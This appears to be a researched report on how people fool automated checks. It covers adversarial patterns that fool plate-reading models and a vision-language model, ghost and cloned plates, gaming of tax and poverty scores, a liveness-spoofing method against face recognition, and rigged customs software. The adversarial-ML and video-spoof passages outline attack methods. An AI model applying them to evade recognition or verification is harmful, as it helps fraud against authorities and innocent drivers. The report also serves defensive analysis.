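average over t of L( f( t(x, d) ), y )

Here x is the scene with the unaltered plate, d is the change the attacker adds, and t(x, d) is the resulting photograph, taken under conditions t (a particular distance, angle and light). The reader f turns that photograph into text probabilities. The attacker wants the output to be the number y, and the loss L is large when the output is far from y. In an untargeted attack, y is the true number and the attacker maximises the loss instead. The attacker restricts d to changes that are physically possible and leave the plate legible to people.

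The attacker starts with an arbitrary d, calculates how a small change to each part of it would affect the loss, adjusts d slightly in the direction that helps the attack, and repeats. This calculation normally requires the plate reader's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Researchers call an attack that uses these weights white-box.

A digital attack does not have to work across varying angles and lighting, because the attacker changes the pixels of a finished photograph and the plate-reading software receives exactly those pixels. But the attacker needs access to the system between the camera and the software, and an insider with that access could probably find an easier way to change a plate number.

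An attacker can alter the plate on a real car but cannot control how the camera captures it. Fine detail blurs with distance because the plate covers fewer pixels. From the side, the pattern looks squashed and slanted. Sunlight, headlights and the camera's own flash change its brightness and contrast. A pattern designed for one set of conditions may fail in another, so the attacker has to find one that works tolerably across many. That pattern will usually be less effective in any given set of conditions than one made only for them.

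### Attacks on real plates, 2019 to 2026

RoLMA, from 2019, was an early attempt to fool a number-plate reader with optimised alterations to a physical plate. Zha and colleagues used spots of light to attack HyperLPR, an open-source reader whose workings they knew in full. During optimisation, they varied the brightness, size and rotation of the plate image to imitate real conditions. On digital images, the reader output the number they had chosen in 89% of targeted attacks and some wrong number in 97% of untargeted ones. They reported a 91% success rate on physical plates. About 94% of the people they asked could still read the plates correctly, and most thought the spots were natural light.

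These rates are high, but Zha and colleagues adjusted the lights by hand, comparing the result with the computed image, and attacked only one number-plate reader.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, asked whether someone with little money or expertise could attack a modern plate reader without covering any of the plate. Their attack, SPAR, is a printed pattern around the plate that interferes with both detecting and reading it. They trained it on 240 photographs of one car and spent under $100, not counting the evaluation. Commercial AI coding assistants wrote all the code and suggested the two technical ideas the attack depended on.

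They made one pattern for disruption and another for impersonation, then photographed the plate from up to 50 feet away in different light. In full sun, the disruption pattern cut the number of correct reads by 60%. The impersonation pattern worked best at dusk, when the reader output the chosen number 17.8% of the time. Across all the physical tests, the figures were 49.2% for disruption and 13.8% for impersonation.

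At night with a camera flash, the disruption pattern backfired and correct reads rose by 35%. Kalidasu and Ganapathy think the pattern helped the software find the plate, which was then easy to read because it reflected the flash strongly. This matters for traffic enforcement because many cameras supply their own infrared light. SPAR has not been shown to work on such cameras, and its designers left infrared for later work.

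Simulating the camera's perspective was essential to the attack. When Kalidasu and Ganapathy left this step out of the optimisation and tested the resulting pattern on digital images, the plate reader correctly read about twice as many plates as it did against the full attack, and successful impersonations fell by 70%.

The attack also required access to the plate reader's model weights, and the researchers did not claim that it would work on another car, plate or system. The number they impersonated differed from the true one by only two characters, so the experiment doesn't show that a driver could impersonate any plate he chose. A success rate of 18% per photograph is also not much use against a camera that takes several photographs of each car and rejects conflicting readings. SPAR is better evidence that such attacks have become cheap to develop than that they threaten working speed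 cameras.

They call the pattern street-legal based on their own reading of a Texas statute and of court cases about plate frames. If they are right, Texas police could not simply order drivers to remove it, and plate-reader operators would have to deal with it in software.

In *CIAplates*, Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues (August 2026) tested more readers using digital number plates, which are electronic displays that some motorists and fleets can now fit instead of ordinary plates. They showed adversarial patterns on commercially available hardware, both on a test bed and in real-world conditions. The attack succeeded against two dedicated plate readers, OpenALPR and Plate Recognizer, and against Qwen3-VL, a general AI model that interprets images, so switching to a general model is not a defence in itself. The alterations covered less than 6.2% of the plate. Because a display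 can change back, an officer who inspected the car later might find nothing wrong.

### Ghost plates in Britain

Drivers have much less need of optimisation where ghost or cloned plates are easy to buy. In December 2025, Britain's All-Party Parliamentary Group for Transport Safety warned in *Ghosts on the road* that as many as one in fifteen vehicles may carry modified, non-compliant plates. The press has repeated the figure since, including in coverage of a BBC *Panorama* programme on ghost plates in September 2026.

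The figure seems to have little evidence behind it. Fraser Sampson, then the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had used it two years earlier in his *Letter to the Secretary of State for Transport* (2023), where he attributed it only to "one recent estimate". A month before the letter, *Mr Loophole issues urgent warning over ‘foolish’ number plate offence* (Chapman, 2023) had described a report by Tony Porter, who had previously held a similar post. Porter's report found some kind of anti-camera technology on 41 of 683 plates (6%, or about one in seventeen) at one dual carriageway near Gatwick airport. This is probably the origin of the estimate.

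With a sample of 683, sampling error alone means the true share on that road could be anywhere between about 4% and 8%. The choice of road is a bigger problem, because traffic near a major airport may include an unusual number of taxis and hire cars. The headline figure of two million motorists appears to come from multiplying that road's 6% by all the cars in the country, which isn't a safe way to estimate the national total.

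The definition of a ghost plate has also shifted. Sampson wrote of drivers who use anti-camera technology, while the parliamentary report counts plates that are "modified" or "non-compliant", which could include a badly spaced plate that cameras can still read. For example, GB News' *Criminals roam free as DVLA number plates crisis floods UK roads* reports that 41% of 1,000 private-hire cars inspected in London had ghost plates, whereas Motor Finance Online describes the same 41% as non-compliant.

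New cameras should give better counts of ghost plates. MAV Systems, a British manufacturer, has been testing one that it says can recognise and read them. A camera near the Dartford Crossing, east of London, detected more than 1,000 a day for months, and two other sites, near the M25 motorway and the Eurotunnel terminal, together recorded more than 2,000 a day. These counts come from MAV Systems, which sells the camera, and appear in Origo's *Új MI-kamerákat vetnek be az autópályákon* (2026), a Hungarian report of a Daily Mail story.

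The detections are also hard to convert into a share of traffic. The company says that some of its cameras process over 50,000 plates a day. If the Dartford camera is one of them, 1,000 detections are about 2% of its reads, well below one in fifteen. If it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary plates, about 500 of the 1,000 detections would be false. A commuter with a ghost plate is also counted again on every trip. Road Safety GB's *Operation Phantom exposes thousands of illegal ‘ghost plates’ in Birmingham* (2025) reports that 4,335 detections came from 2,961 vehicles in a two-week trial of another manufacturer's cameras there.

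In London, 10–15% of traffic offences, around 13,000 a month, were rejected because the plates were unreadable, according to a passage of the parliamentary report quoted in Regtransfers' *UK's flawed number plates system*. Dirt and damage must explain some of these. But people who intend to break the rules have the most reason to hide their plates, so unreadable plates could well be more common among offenders than among drivers in general. In December 2025 a minister said in a parliamentary answer that nobody had assessed the losses from obscured or false plates, as Parallel Parliament's *Automatic Number Plate Recognition* (2025) records.

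#### Who makes the plates

Private businesses make Britain's number plates, and 34,455 of them are registered with the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA). They must check a customer's identity and right to the number. But anyone can join the register for £40, without vetting, according to the Vehicle Identification Group's *Ghost Plates Panel Event* (2025), a letter from a group of specialists that includes Sampson and Porter. The group found over 135 registered suppliers willing to make cloned plates. The BBC found some suppliers openly offering ghost plates without asking for proof of identity, according to SlashGear's *New Traffic Cameras Can Detect 'Ghost Plates' Designed To Escape The Law* (2026).

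Five or six DVLA staff monitor all number-plate suppliers, and they audited 23% of them in five years, according to GB News. At that rate, a supplier would be audited about once every 22 years. Jervis, in *New AI ANPR camera tech exposes UK 'ghost' number plate epidemic*, cites a BBC freedom-of-information request showing that the DVLA had six officers doing this work and had removed only two suppliers since 2020.

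About 30,000 cloned plates were already thought to exist in Parliament's 2007–08 session, when the Public Accounts Committee described registering suppliers as a remedy in its *Select Committee on Public Accounts Fifth Report*. False plates have since become more valuable. Sampson argued that low-emission zones and similar schemes give ordinary motorists, as well as criminals, a financial reason to deceive the cameras.

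### The officer's eye and the camera's

A ghost plate looks normal to a passing officer, who sees it in visible light. Some British forces now give officers infrared viewers so that they can see the plate roughly as the camera records it. Greater Manchester Police tried this after two of its constables saw the device in use in West Yorkshire, according to the College of Policing's *Identifying ghost license plates*, which classes the practice as untested. An officer reads an adversarial plate correctly but may well notice something odd around it. A good cloned plate deceives both the officer and the camera until somebody compares the car with the register.

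Cameras can check far more cars than an officer can, though the officer has the advantage of being able to stop a car and find out who is driving. At that volume, even a small error rate produces many errors. Suppose a network makes a million reads a day and 1% are wrong. That is 10,000 wrong reads a day, even if nobody is trying to deceive it. Suppose also that 30% of the wrong reads match another registered car's plate. If the network only enforces speed limits and one car in a hundred is speeding, 100 of the misread cars are speeding, and 30 innocent owners a day could get a ticket. If it collects a toll from every car, all 10,000 wrong reads matter, and 3,000 innocent owners a day appear to have used the road.

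An officer who misreads 5% of plates has five times the network's error rate. But if he reads 200 plates in a shift, he makes only ten mistakes, and he can correct them by looking again.

The BBC's *Drivers get Dart fines despite not using crossing* reports that drivers from across Britain have received penalties for the Dartford Crossing without having been there, apparently because cameras confused similar plates. Sampson calculated that even 97% accuracy would mean up to 2.4 million misreads a day nationally. Most misreads lead to no penalty, because most of the cars have done nothing the cameras were checking for.

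### Defending the camera

The most direct way to counter ghost plates is to take several kinds of image. MAV's camera compares an infrared picture with a colour one, and a plate that is legible only in colour is suspicious. The operator can read the number from the colour image and fine the driver for the plate as well. According to Auto Express' *New tech to crack down on drivers using ‘stealth plates’*, Wolverhampton was the first English council to install detection cameras of this general kind, and drivers they catch face a £100 penalty. A colour camera needs enough visible light, though, and dirt can also make a plate look suspicious, so someone should check the picture before the council sends a penalty.

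To detect cloned plates, software can estimate the car's make, model and colour from the photograph and compare them with the register. Extra images don't help with clones, because a cloned plate looks right in any light. If this check caught nine in ten of the wrong matches in the toll example, it would reduce the number of wrongly identified owners from 3,000 to 300. The check also works against adversarial plates, unless the attacker impersonates a similar car. A cloner can evade it by copying the plate of a car of the same model and colour.

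Location helps detect cloned plates. If cameras read the same number in London and, an hour later, in Manchester, about 320 km away by road, at least one of the plates is false. The readings don't show which, so the operator should hold back both penalties until someone has investigated. The check fails if the real car is parked at home, out of sight of any camera. It also requires the authority to keep records of where innocent people have driven, which reduces their privacy for a check that mainly protects owners from other people's fines.

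Adversarial patterns are probably the easiest of the three deceptions for a reviewer to correct, because people can read the true number. To counter them before review, Kalidasu and Ganapathy suggest compressing and re-sharpening each image, which can remove small alterations, and limiting how strongly any one feature can affect the model's output. Operators can also train the plate reader on adversarial examples. Asavisanu and colleagues conclude that countermeasures to their attack on digital plates are practical. Keeping the model's weights secret makes adversarial patterns harder to optimise, but a former employee or contractor may still have a copy.

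The remaining defence is to control who can make a plate. The parliamentary group recommended a standard design with security features, far fewer sellers, annual fees, regular audits and heavier penalties for drivers. The group's inquiry received money from the British Number Plates Manufacturers Association, whose members might gain from a market with fewer sellers, but the case for audits doesn't depend on trusting the group. In January 2026 the government was still considering tighter checks on suppliers. Its main step since then was to fund a national roads policing centre in September that shares data between forces and tests detection goggles, according to the Department for Transport's *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team*.

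Stricter rules for registered suppliers would not stop people from covering a plate with leaves or buying a "show plate", which sellers supply with any text for use off the road. Regtransfers doubts that the recommendations go far enough and points to digital plates abroad that carry electronic identification as well as visible text. The electronic signal would make a copied number easier to detect. But *CIAplates* demonstrates that a programmable display also gives the plate's owner a new way to deceive any camera that still relies on the image.

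## How do people game automated tax and benefit checks?

Tax and benefit checks rely heavily on figures that taxpayers and claimants supply, so they can influence the result without touching any equipment. They can change an answer on a form, leave out some sales or invent an expense.

Computer scientists study this behaviour under the name strategic classification. In the standard model, an authority announces a rule that accepts or rejects people based on measured features, such as income or the number of rooms in a home. Anyone can change a feature at some cost. They do so only if the change turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than the acceptance is worth. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, write this as a choice. A person with true features x presents the features x̂ that maximise

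u × 1[x̂ is accepted] − c(x, x̂)

Here u is the value of being accepted, the bracket equals 1 if the rule accepts x̂ and 0 if it doesn't, and c is the cost of presenting x̂ instead of x. The person's real situation doesn't change.

Suppose a benefit is worth 100 and goes to every household with a poverty score of 50 or less, where lower scores mean poorer households. Lowering the reported score by one point takes effort, paperwork and risk equivalent to losing 20. A household with a true score of 53 would lose 60 to reach 50 and gain 100, leaving it 40 ahead. A household at 57 would lose 140, so it doesn't try. The break-even score is 55, so households between 50 and 55 lower their reported scores to exactly 50, since going further would add to their losses and gain them nothing. Too many scores right at a cut-off are therefore a sign of gaming.

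Now suppose 500 households have true scores between 45 and 50, another 500 have true scores between 50 and 55, and one household in five in each group would never lie. When the cut-off is 50, the 400 households above it that are willing to lie get a benefit they aren't entitled to. The authority could keep them all out by moving the cut-off to 45, which is out of reach for anyone with a true score above 50. But the 500 entitled households between 45 and 50 would then have to lie to pass. Of these, 400 would do so, at an average cost of 50 each, and the other 100 would lose a benefit they qualify for.

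The new cut-off also hurts people who would lie but find it difficult. If each point costs a household 50 instead of 20, it can afford to lower its score by only two points. A household with a true score of 48 then can't reach 45, while a better-advised household with the same score can.

### Gaming, improvement and correction

People have good reasons to respond to a rule, and many of their responses make its decisions more accurate. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) count a response as gaming only if it is socially undesirable and wins someone an unwarranted result. Their definition doesn't cover people who use their knowledge of a rule to become genuinely eligible or to avoid an unjustified refusal.

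Gaming may look much the same in the data as better compliance or the correction of an error, because in all three cases a figure changes soon after the person learns that it matters. A firm that starts declaring all its sales to avoid being flagged is complying better, as the tax authority wanted. A claimant who gets a long-closed savings account removed from her file is correcting an error. A firm that declares all its sales and then invents costs to cancel them out is gaming the check.

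Moving the cut-off blurs the distinction, because a household with a true score of 48 that reports 45 is lying but gets only what the original rule would have given it.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia introduced a system much like the one in the example. For the Census of the Poor, interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods and asked about housing, utilities, education and family members. A computer program turned the answers into a score from 0, the poorest, to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but municipalities ran the interviews and processed the data.

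Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the scores of about 18 million people in urban areas, collected between 1994 and 2003. They found no clear jump at the cut-off in the early years. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more people scored just below the cut-off than just above it, and the gap grew over time. Household surveys that did not affect benefits showed no such jump, so a real change in poverty is an unlikely explanation.

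Much of the evidence points to local politicians and their staff. Camacho and Conover looked for families in the same municipality and month whose answers were almost identical, and flagged about 415,000 people. Of these, 97% scored below the cut-off, compared with about half of the people in a national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with roughly 45,000 people in a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods but had the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and all scored 31. Households are unlikely to have arranged this among themselves, and the records listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person.

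The jump was larger in municipalities with closer mayoral elections, which is consistent with politicians trading benefits for votes. This is only a correlation, but Camacho and Conover found some further support in the timing of the interviews. Before the formula was released, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities conducted unusually many of them around elections. In the published version of the study, Camacho and Conover (2011) call this early behaviour strategic and the later score changes corrupt.

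When Camacho and Conover recalculated the program's scores from the recorded answers, the results usually matched, so the false information must have been entered before the scores were calculated. An auditor who checked only the calculation would have missed most of it.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an estimate from Camacho and Conover that the manipulation was equivalent to 7% of Colombia's health and social security budget. Households can also game a poverty score, and there were stories in Colombia of families hiding possessions and borrowing children. The paper also cites research by Banerjee and others in which a new census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey.

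### When Ecuador cross-checked sales

An authority can make lying harder by comparing what people report with someone else's records. Ecuador first did this on a large scale in 2011 and 2012. To deduct their purchases for value-added tax (VAT), firms there must list how much they bought from each supplier. The tax authority added up these lists to estimate each supplier's sales, and also used data from card companies, customs and banks. It then emailed almost 8,000 firms whose declared revenue was too low and asked them to amend their returns.

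Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, found that only 10–20% of the firms did so. Some of the others never received the message, but most ignored it, and legal constraints made it hard for the authority to prosecute them.

The firms that amended their returns raised their declared revenue substantially, but they also declared 96 cents of extra costs for every extra dollar of revenue. Firms pay tax on profit, so the authority gained very little. Its sample letter shows a firm that declared $190,500 of revenue when the authority had found $255,300, a gap of $64,800. Ecuadorian firms had to give 15% of their profit to employees and pay 25% tax on the rest. If this firm corrected only its revenue, it would owe another $13,770 in tax. If it also added 96 cents of costs per extra dollar of revenue, it would owe another $551.

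Firms declared much more when the letter told them how much revenue the authority had found. The first round of letters left out this figure, and firms that amended their returns added only 36 cents per dollar of the gap. When later rounds included it, firms added 93 cents per dollar, and 36% of those that amended matched the figure exactly. The figure was a minimum, because it covered only sales that somebody else had reported. Disclosing it led firms to declare more of the revenue the authority already knew about, but also showed them how much they could go on hiding.

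Some of the added costs may have been real. Ecuador's tax officials paid close attention to a firm's profit as a share of its revenue when choosing whom to audit, and many owners and accountants knew this. Suppose a firm has revenue of 1,000 and costs of 700, but wants to declare a profit of only 100 instead of 300. It could declare its true revenue and inflate its costs to 900, but the resulting 10% margin would look suspiciously low. It could get a more normal-looking margin of 25% by declaring revenue of 400 and costs of 300, which understates both its sales and its real costs. If the authority then makes the firm report more revenue, some of the costs the firm adds will be genuine.

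Carrillo and colleagues still doubt that most of these firms were correcting honest mistakes. More than a quarter of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue, and over half of the notifications involved gaps of more than $50,000. Firms also tended to add costs that are hard to verify, most often under "Other Administrative Costs". Without an expensive audit, the authority couldn't tell which of these costs were real.

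### A rule that expects people to game it

In Colombia and Ecuador, people found the part of a check that was easiest to change. Björkegren and colleagues tried to allow for this in advance by measuring how easily people can change each feature and giving less weight to the easy ones. They tested the method in Kenya with 1,557 people who installed a research app. The app recorded how they used their phones and paid them according to what it predicted about them, much as Kenyan lending apps use phone data to decide how much to lend.

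Their model differs from the cut-off example because payment rises gradually with a score, and each further change costs more than the one before. A person who would naturally send x₀ texts a week, and gets β for each text, chooses the number x that maximises

βx − ½c(x − x₀)²

The best choice is x = x₀ + β/c, so the person sends β/c more texts than usual. That number is large when c, which measures how hard this behaviour is to change, is small.

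To estimate the costs, the researchers ran weekly challenges that paid people random amounts for a single behaviour, such as three shillings for each text. The online appendix to the latest version of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) lists the estimated cost, c, as about 0.035 for sending a text and 1.11 for receiving a call. A payment of one US cent per action would add about 29 sent texts a week, but less than one received call. Incoming calls are hard to fake because someone else has to make them.

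A standard prediction rule finds the weights that best fit people's natural behaviour. The manipulation-robust rule uses the weights that will fit best after people have responded to them:

minimise the average of [y − α − β(x₀ + β/c)]²

Here y is the payment the designer would ideally make and α is a fixed amount. The standard rule leaves out β/c. In the rule for predicting high income, accounting for gaming reduced the weight on sent texts by almost three-quarters but the weight on outgoing calls by only 13%.

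In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (roughly $10) if the app predicted that they had a certain trait, such as a high income. The researchers showed some of them the exact formula, along with a calculator for trying out different behaviour. The table gives the typical payment error, averaged over three traits, as reported in the 2020 version of the paper.

| | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
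|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Manipulation-robust rule | $3.80 | $4.31 |

A later version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), reports that disclosure reduced the standard rule's performance by 23% and the robust rule's by 9.3%. These estimates are fairly uncertain statistically, but the robust rule clearly lost less.

Neither rule would identify poor households well. Twelve phone behaviours together explained only about 2% of the variation in participants' incomes, so the app's predictions were poor even before anyone tried to manipulate them. The experiment is better evidence about how to limit the damage from gaming than about whether phone data should decide who gets money.

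A tax authority would also struggle to copy the method, since it can't easily pay firms to practise faking their returns. Surveys may be a cheaper substitute. The researchers asked people how they would respond to hypothetical payments and built new rules from the answers. Their model predicts that the survey-based rule for income would achieve about four-fifths of the full method's improvement, but the rule for intelligence would achieve none.

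### Hidden sales, false invoices and borrowed faces

Ecuador's cross-check could find only sales that left a record elsewhere, for example with a client firm or a card company. When someone pays cash for a coffee, the main evidence of the sale is the record in the shop's till. Sales-suppression software deletes some of these records and adjusts the totals so the books still balance. Certified tills are meant to prevent this. A protected component numbers every sale and adds a digital signature linked to the previous sale, so a deletion leaves a gap that an inspector can find.

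A certified till can't record a sale that nobody enters. In Tianjin, China, prosecutors found that several fuel companies had taken customers' money through personal and third-party payment codes, issued no invoices and filed false tax declarations, according to China Daily's *SPP targets refined oil tax evasion* (2026). The case led to the recovery of nearly 18.1 million yuan. To find such sales, an authority needs evidence that the seller doesn't control, such as how much fuel a station bought. Prosecutors in Shanxi province used data models to produce more than 1,600 leads on filling stations suspected of underpaying tax, and helped recover over 288 million yuan.

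False invoices record sales that never happened, so a firm that buys one can claim costs it never had or VAT it never paid. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* describes a group in Shanghai that obtained such invoices by getting past the face-recognition check on a government tax platform. The group bought personal information and high-definition photographs on the black market, then used an app to turn the photographs into videos of the faces nodding, blinking and opening their mouths. It fed these videos to the platform in place of the phone camera's picture. Passing the check allowed the group's shell company to issue clients invoices with a total face value of 500 million yuan ($76.2 million), although the tax lost would have been only a fraction of that. Prosecutors charged two people, who had been operating since 2018.

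This worked because the platform accepted the video as live camera footage. More accurate face recognition would not have stopped it, because the video showed the right face. A clerk at a counter would have known that nobody was there, though a clerk can also be bribed or shown a forged identity card.

Generative AI makes it cheaper to forge many documents, including receipts, payslips and bank statements. In the model of strategic classification, this lowers the cost of changing a feature. If the cost in the poverty-score example fell from 20 to 5 per point, cheating would be worthwhile for households up to 20 points above the cut-off, instead of only those up to 5 points above it.

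It is unclear how much of today's fraud uses documents made with AI. Official Chinese figures from April 2026 show that false invoices are common, but not how many involved AI. *China steps up fight against tax-related crimes* (Li, 2026) reports that in two years the authorities identified more than 7.38 million false VAT invoices, inspected over 130,000 firms suspected of invoice fraud and recovered 24.6 billion yuan ($3.6 billion) in export tax rebates. Many of the invoices probably required no forgery because, as in Shanghai, a registered company can get a genuine invoice for a fictitious sale.

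AI forgeries are a bigger threat where an agency accepts a picture of a document as proof. The agency can protect itself by getting the figures directly from the bank or employer. Cheats would then have a reason to concentrate on claims that no outsider can confirm, as firms in Ecuador did with their administrative costs.

### Does it help to keep the rules secret?

Tax authorities commonly hide their audit rules, reasoning that people can't game rules they don't know. The Kenyan experiment gives this some support. High earners there tended to make more calls and send fewer texts, but participants who were told only to use their phones like a high earner made fewer calls and sent more texts on average. Those who saw the formula changed both behaviours in the direction that paid more. These averages are noisy, but payment errors were also larger when the formula was shown, which again suggests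 that hiding it helped.

It is hard to keep a rule secret from the people who would profit from knowing it. In Colombia, the jump appeared after the government had explained the formula to the municipal officials who ran the interviews, so hiding it from claimants would not have stopped the officials. Ecuador's authority also kept its method of choosing firms for the notifications confidential, but firms knew that profit margins mattered in audits. People can also learn a rule by watching who gets caught. Björkegren and colleagues cite research from Chile, by Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, in which fish sellers facing more inspections learned how the inspectors worked and became better at evading a sales ban.

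Authorities that rely on secrecy therefore tend to retrain their models once people have adapted. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with a rule based on three behaviours, in which the most predictive one was also easy to fake. The rule's average squared error was 0.27 on natural behaviour and 3,961 once people responded. Retraining cut the error to 626 the first time and 8.4 the second. After 100 rounds it was 2.1, still slightly worse than the 1.94 that the manipulation-robust rule achieved at the first attempt. When each retraining used only data from the latest round, the rule's weights swung back and forth without settling. The researchers chose an extreme case, in which some people could fake their behaviour ten times as easily as others, but in real use every failed round would mean wrong decisions about people.

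A rule can also change how easy gaming is. Alhanouti and colleagues give the example of American universities that stopped requiring admissions tests, after which demand for test preparation fell and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. In their simulations, a university that anticipated these shifts accepted slightly worse results in the first year and suffered less gaming in the next. A tax formula that stays in place for years likewise makes gaming easier by giving advisers time to develop and sell ways around it.

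#### What secrecy can hide

Cofone and Strandburg think agencies exaggerate the danger of disclosure. In their 2019 article, *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, they argued that people have limited power to game even a fully transparent system, and set out the narrow circumstances in which disclosure is likely to help them. Knowing a rule helps a cheat only if he can easily change what the rule measures without changing the underlying facts, and the agency can't check. A published rule that large families get more money is little use to a childless couple if the agency looks up birth records.

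Their 2026 article adds that an agency, though supposed to act for the public, may use warnings about gaming as an excuse to hide that its model is inaccurate, biased or badly designed. Cofone and Strandburg don't want the agency to decide alone what to disclose. They would start with the model's error rates, broken down by type of error and by social group. Suppose a model wrongly flags tenants twice as often as homeowners. A claimant can't do much with this information, but a court or a journalist can. Under their proposal, such a strong disparity would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the agency could try to rebut. Some of the details might go only to selected audiences.

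They accept that gaming does real harm, including wasted effort and benefits that go to the wrong people. Their position also conflicts less with the Kenyan results than it first appears to, because the experiment disclosed exact weights and gave people a calculator, which is about as much as disclosure can help a cheat. Error rates or a description of the training data would have helped participants much less, and an agency could publish these while keeping its weights secret.

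Cofone and Strandburg cite two models that go further and suggest that a transparent rule can be more accurate than a hidden one. Ghalme and others (2021) found this when they compared a hidden rule with a transparent one designed to withstand gaming. Wang and others (2022) found that transparency may improve accuracy even when gaming takes little effort.

The poverty-score example shows one way this can happen. The authority sets the cut-off at 45 because it expects households to know about it and lower their scores by up to five points. If the authority keeps the new cut-off secret, a household with a true score of 48 may still think the limit is 50. It reports its score honestly and loses a benefit it is entitled to. A household with a score of 52 pays 40 to reach 50 and is refused. The adjustment fails because it relies on households knowing the real cut-off.

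Transparency can also help if the people who deserve a good decision can respond more easily than others. Björkegren and colleagues note that gaming then becomes informative, because people's responses show which of them deserve that decision. For example, if a tax authority announces that it will ask for delivery records, a firm with real purchases can easily produce them, while a firm that invented its purchases has to forge them.

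#### Random cut-offs and random audits

An authority can also publish its whole method and leave part of the result to chance. Alhanouti and colleagues list several proposals for classifiers that use randomness to blur the boundary between acceptance and rejection. Suppose the authority in the poverty-score example picks a random cut-off between 45 and 55 for each household. Each point of faking now raises the chance of acceptance by 10 percentage points. That increase is worth 10 to the household but costs 20, so households have no reason to fake their scores.

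| Cut-off | Households wrongly paid | Households wrongly refused | Total spent on faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, published | 400 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 45, published | 0 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Drawn at random from 45 to 55 | about 125 | about 125 | 0 |

The random cut-off makes fewer mistakes than the original rule but more than the stricter one. It also treats identical households differently, which an agency would struggle to defend when deciding who gets money. Random selection is easier to justify for audits, because an honest person who is picked loses time but still gets the right result.

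Random audits can't be gamed through the return, because nothing on it affects the chance of selection. If Ecuador had chosen all its audits this way, firms would have had no reason to understate their sales and costs together to improve their reported profit margins. But at realistic rates, random audits are a weak deterrent. If a taxpayer can hide 100 in tax and would owe that tax plus a penalty of 100 if caught, the chance of being caught must be above 50% to deter him, assuming he cares only about the average outcome. With a penalty of 900, it must be above 10%.

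Random audits are more useful for finding out whether people are gaming the main system. Suppose an authority selects 900 firms a year with a risk score and another 100 at random. If the score-based audits find less evasion each year, firms may have become more honest, or they may have learned how to keep their scores low. Greater honesty is the more likely explanation if evasion is also falling among the random firms, but if it is steady or rising there, firms have probably learned to keep their scores low. The authority would also need random audits to work out the full error rates that Cofone and Strandburg want it to publish.

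## How do officials get around systems meant to constrain them?

Authorities also use random selection to control their own staff. If a computer picks the official who handles a case, a taxpayer can't arrange a bribe with a friendly one in advance. More than 100 customs agencies use ASYCUDA, software that by default assigns import declarations to inspectors at random, taking their workload into account. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) examines how insiders got around random assignment in Madagascar.

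### The port of Toamasina

Border taxes supplied 48% of Madagascar's tax revenue in 2019, and most of them came through the port of Toamasina. About 16 inspectors worked there, each overseeing about $17 million of tax a year. Their salary of roughly $11,000 was 21 times the country's GDP per head, so they had good jobs to lose. But in a national survey, only 6% of inspectors said that unethical conduct led to sanctions.

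Importers mostly leave customs to a broker, a licensed agent who files a declaration of the goods and their value. Tax depends on that value, so the usual fraud is to understate it. The customs software is supposed to assign each new declaration to the logged-in inspector with the fewest waiting. The inspector checks the papers, and sometimes the cargo, and can raise the value or report fraud before the broker pays and the goods leave the port.

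A broker with an undervalued shipment wants an inspector who will let it through. To get one, he needs help from someone who can interfere with the software or from the port manager, who may reassign declarations when an inspector is absent.

### A statistical test for a rigged draw

Chalendard and colleagues had no records of bribes, so they looked for brokers whose declarations reached the same inspector too often. In an average half-year, 46 brokers filed 173 declarations each. Suppose, to simplify, that all 16 inspectors are equally busy. Each should then receive about one-sixteenth of a broker's declarations:

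expected number = 173 × 1/16 ≈ 10.8

standard deviation = √(173 × 1/16 × 15/16) ≈ 3.2

The standard deviation measures how much the number typically differs from the expected 10.8 by luck. An inspector with 25 of the broker's declarations is more than four standard deviations above that. With an honest draw, a given inspector would get that many from a given broker about once in 12,000 half-years.

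With 736 broker-inspector pairs to check, however, some will look odd by chance. A threshold of 20 declarations would flag four or five honest pairs every half-year. Raising it to 25 would reduce that to about one false alarm every eight and a half years.

Inspectors don't all work at the same pace. One who handles a tenth of the port's declarations should get about 17 from this broker, so 25 would be less than two standard deviations above the expected number and hardly suspicious. Chalendard and colleagues therefore assumed that each inspector's expected share of any broker's declarations was the same as their share of all the port's declarations. They simulated random assignment thousands of times, allowing for uncertainty about those shares, and flagged only inspector-broker pairs whose totals would almost never occur by chance.

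Before the authorities changed the system in November 2017, 10.3% of declarations belonged to flagged pairs. Somewhat fewer were rigged, because some, like about 11 of the 25 in the example, would have reached the same inspector anyway.

Most of the imbalance arose in the software's initial assignments. The port manager reassigned only 6% of declarations, though his changes made the imbalance worse. An outside auditor noticed that somebody was using the system's administrator account several times a day, when it is normally needed a few times a year. The auditor also saw long queues outside the office of the head of IT, who had no obvious reason to receive visitors. One inspector complained, "I never get the good declarations." When the researchers showed the port manager their early results, he acknowledged that manipulation was common.

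### Was it corruption?

The declarations of flagged pairs got less scrutiny than others, although they deserved more because they had higher risk scores, faced higher tax rates and tended to give lower prices than other imports of the same goods. For every 10 percentage points by which an inspector's share of a broker's declarations exceeded the expected share, clearance took 20% less time, a saving of about four hours. In the example, 25 declarations instead of 11 is an excess of about 8 points. The chance that the inspector recorded a fraud fell by 2.8 points, from an average of 8%. Inspectors also raised the declared values and tax bills by less.

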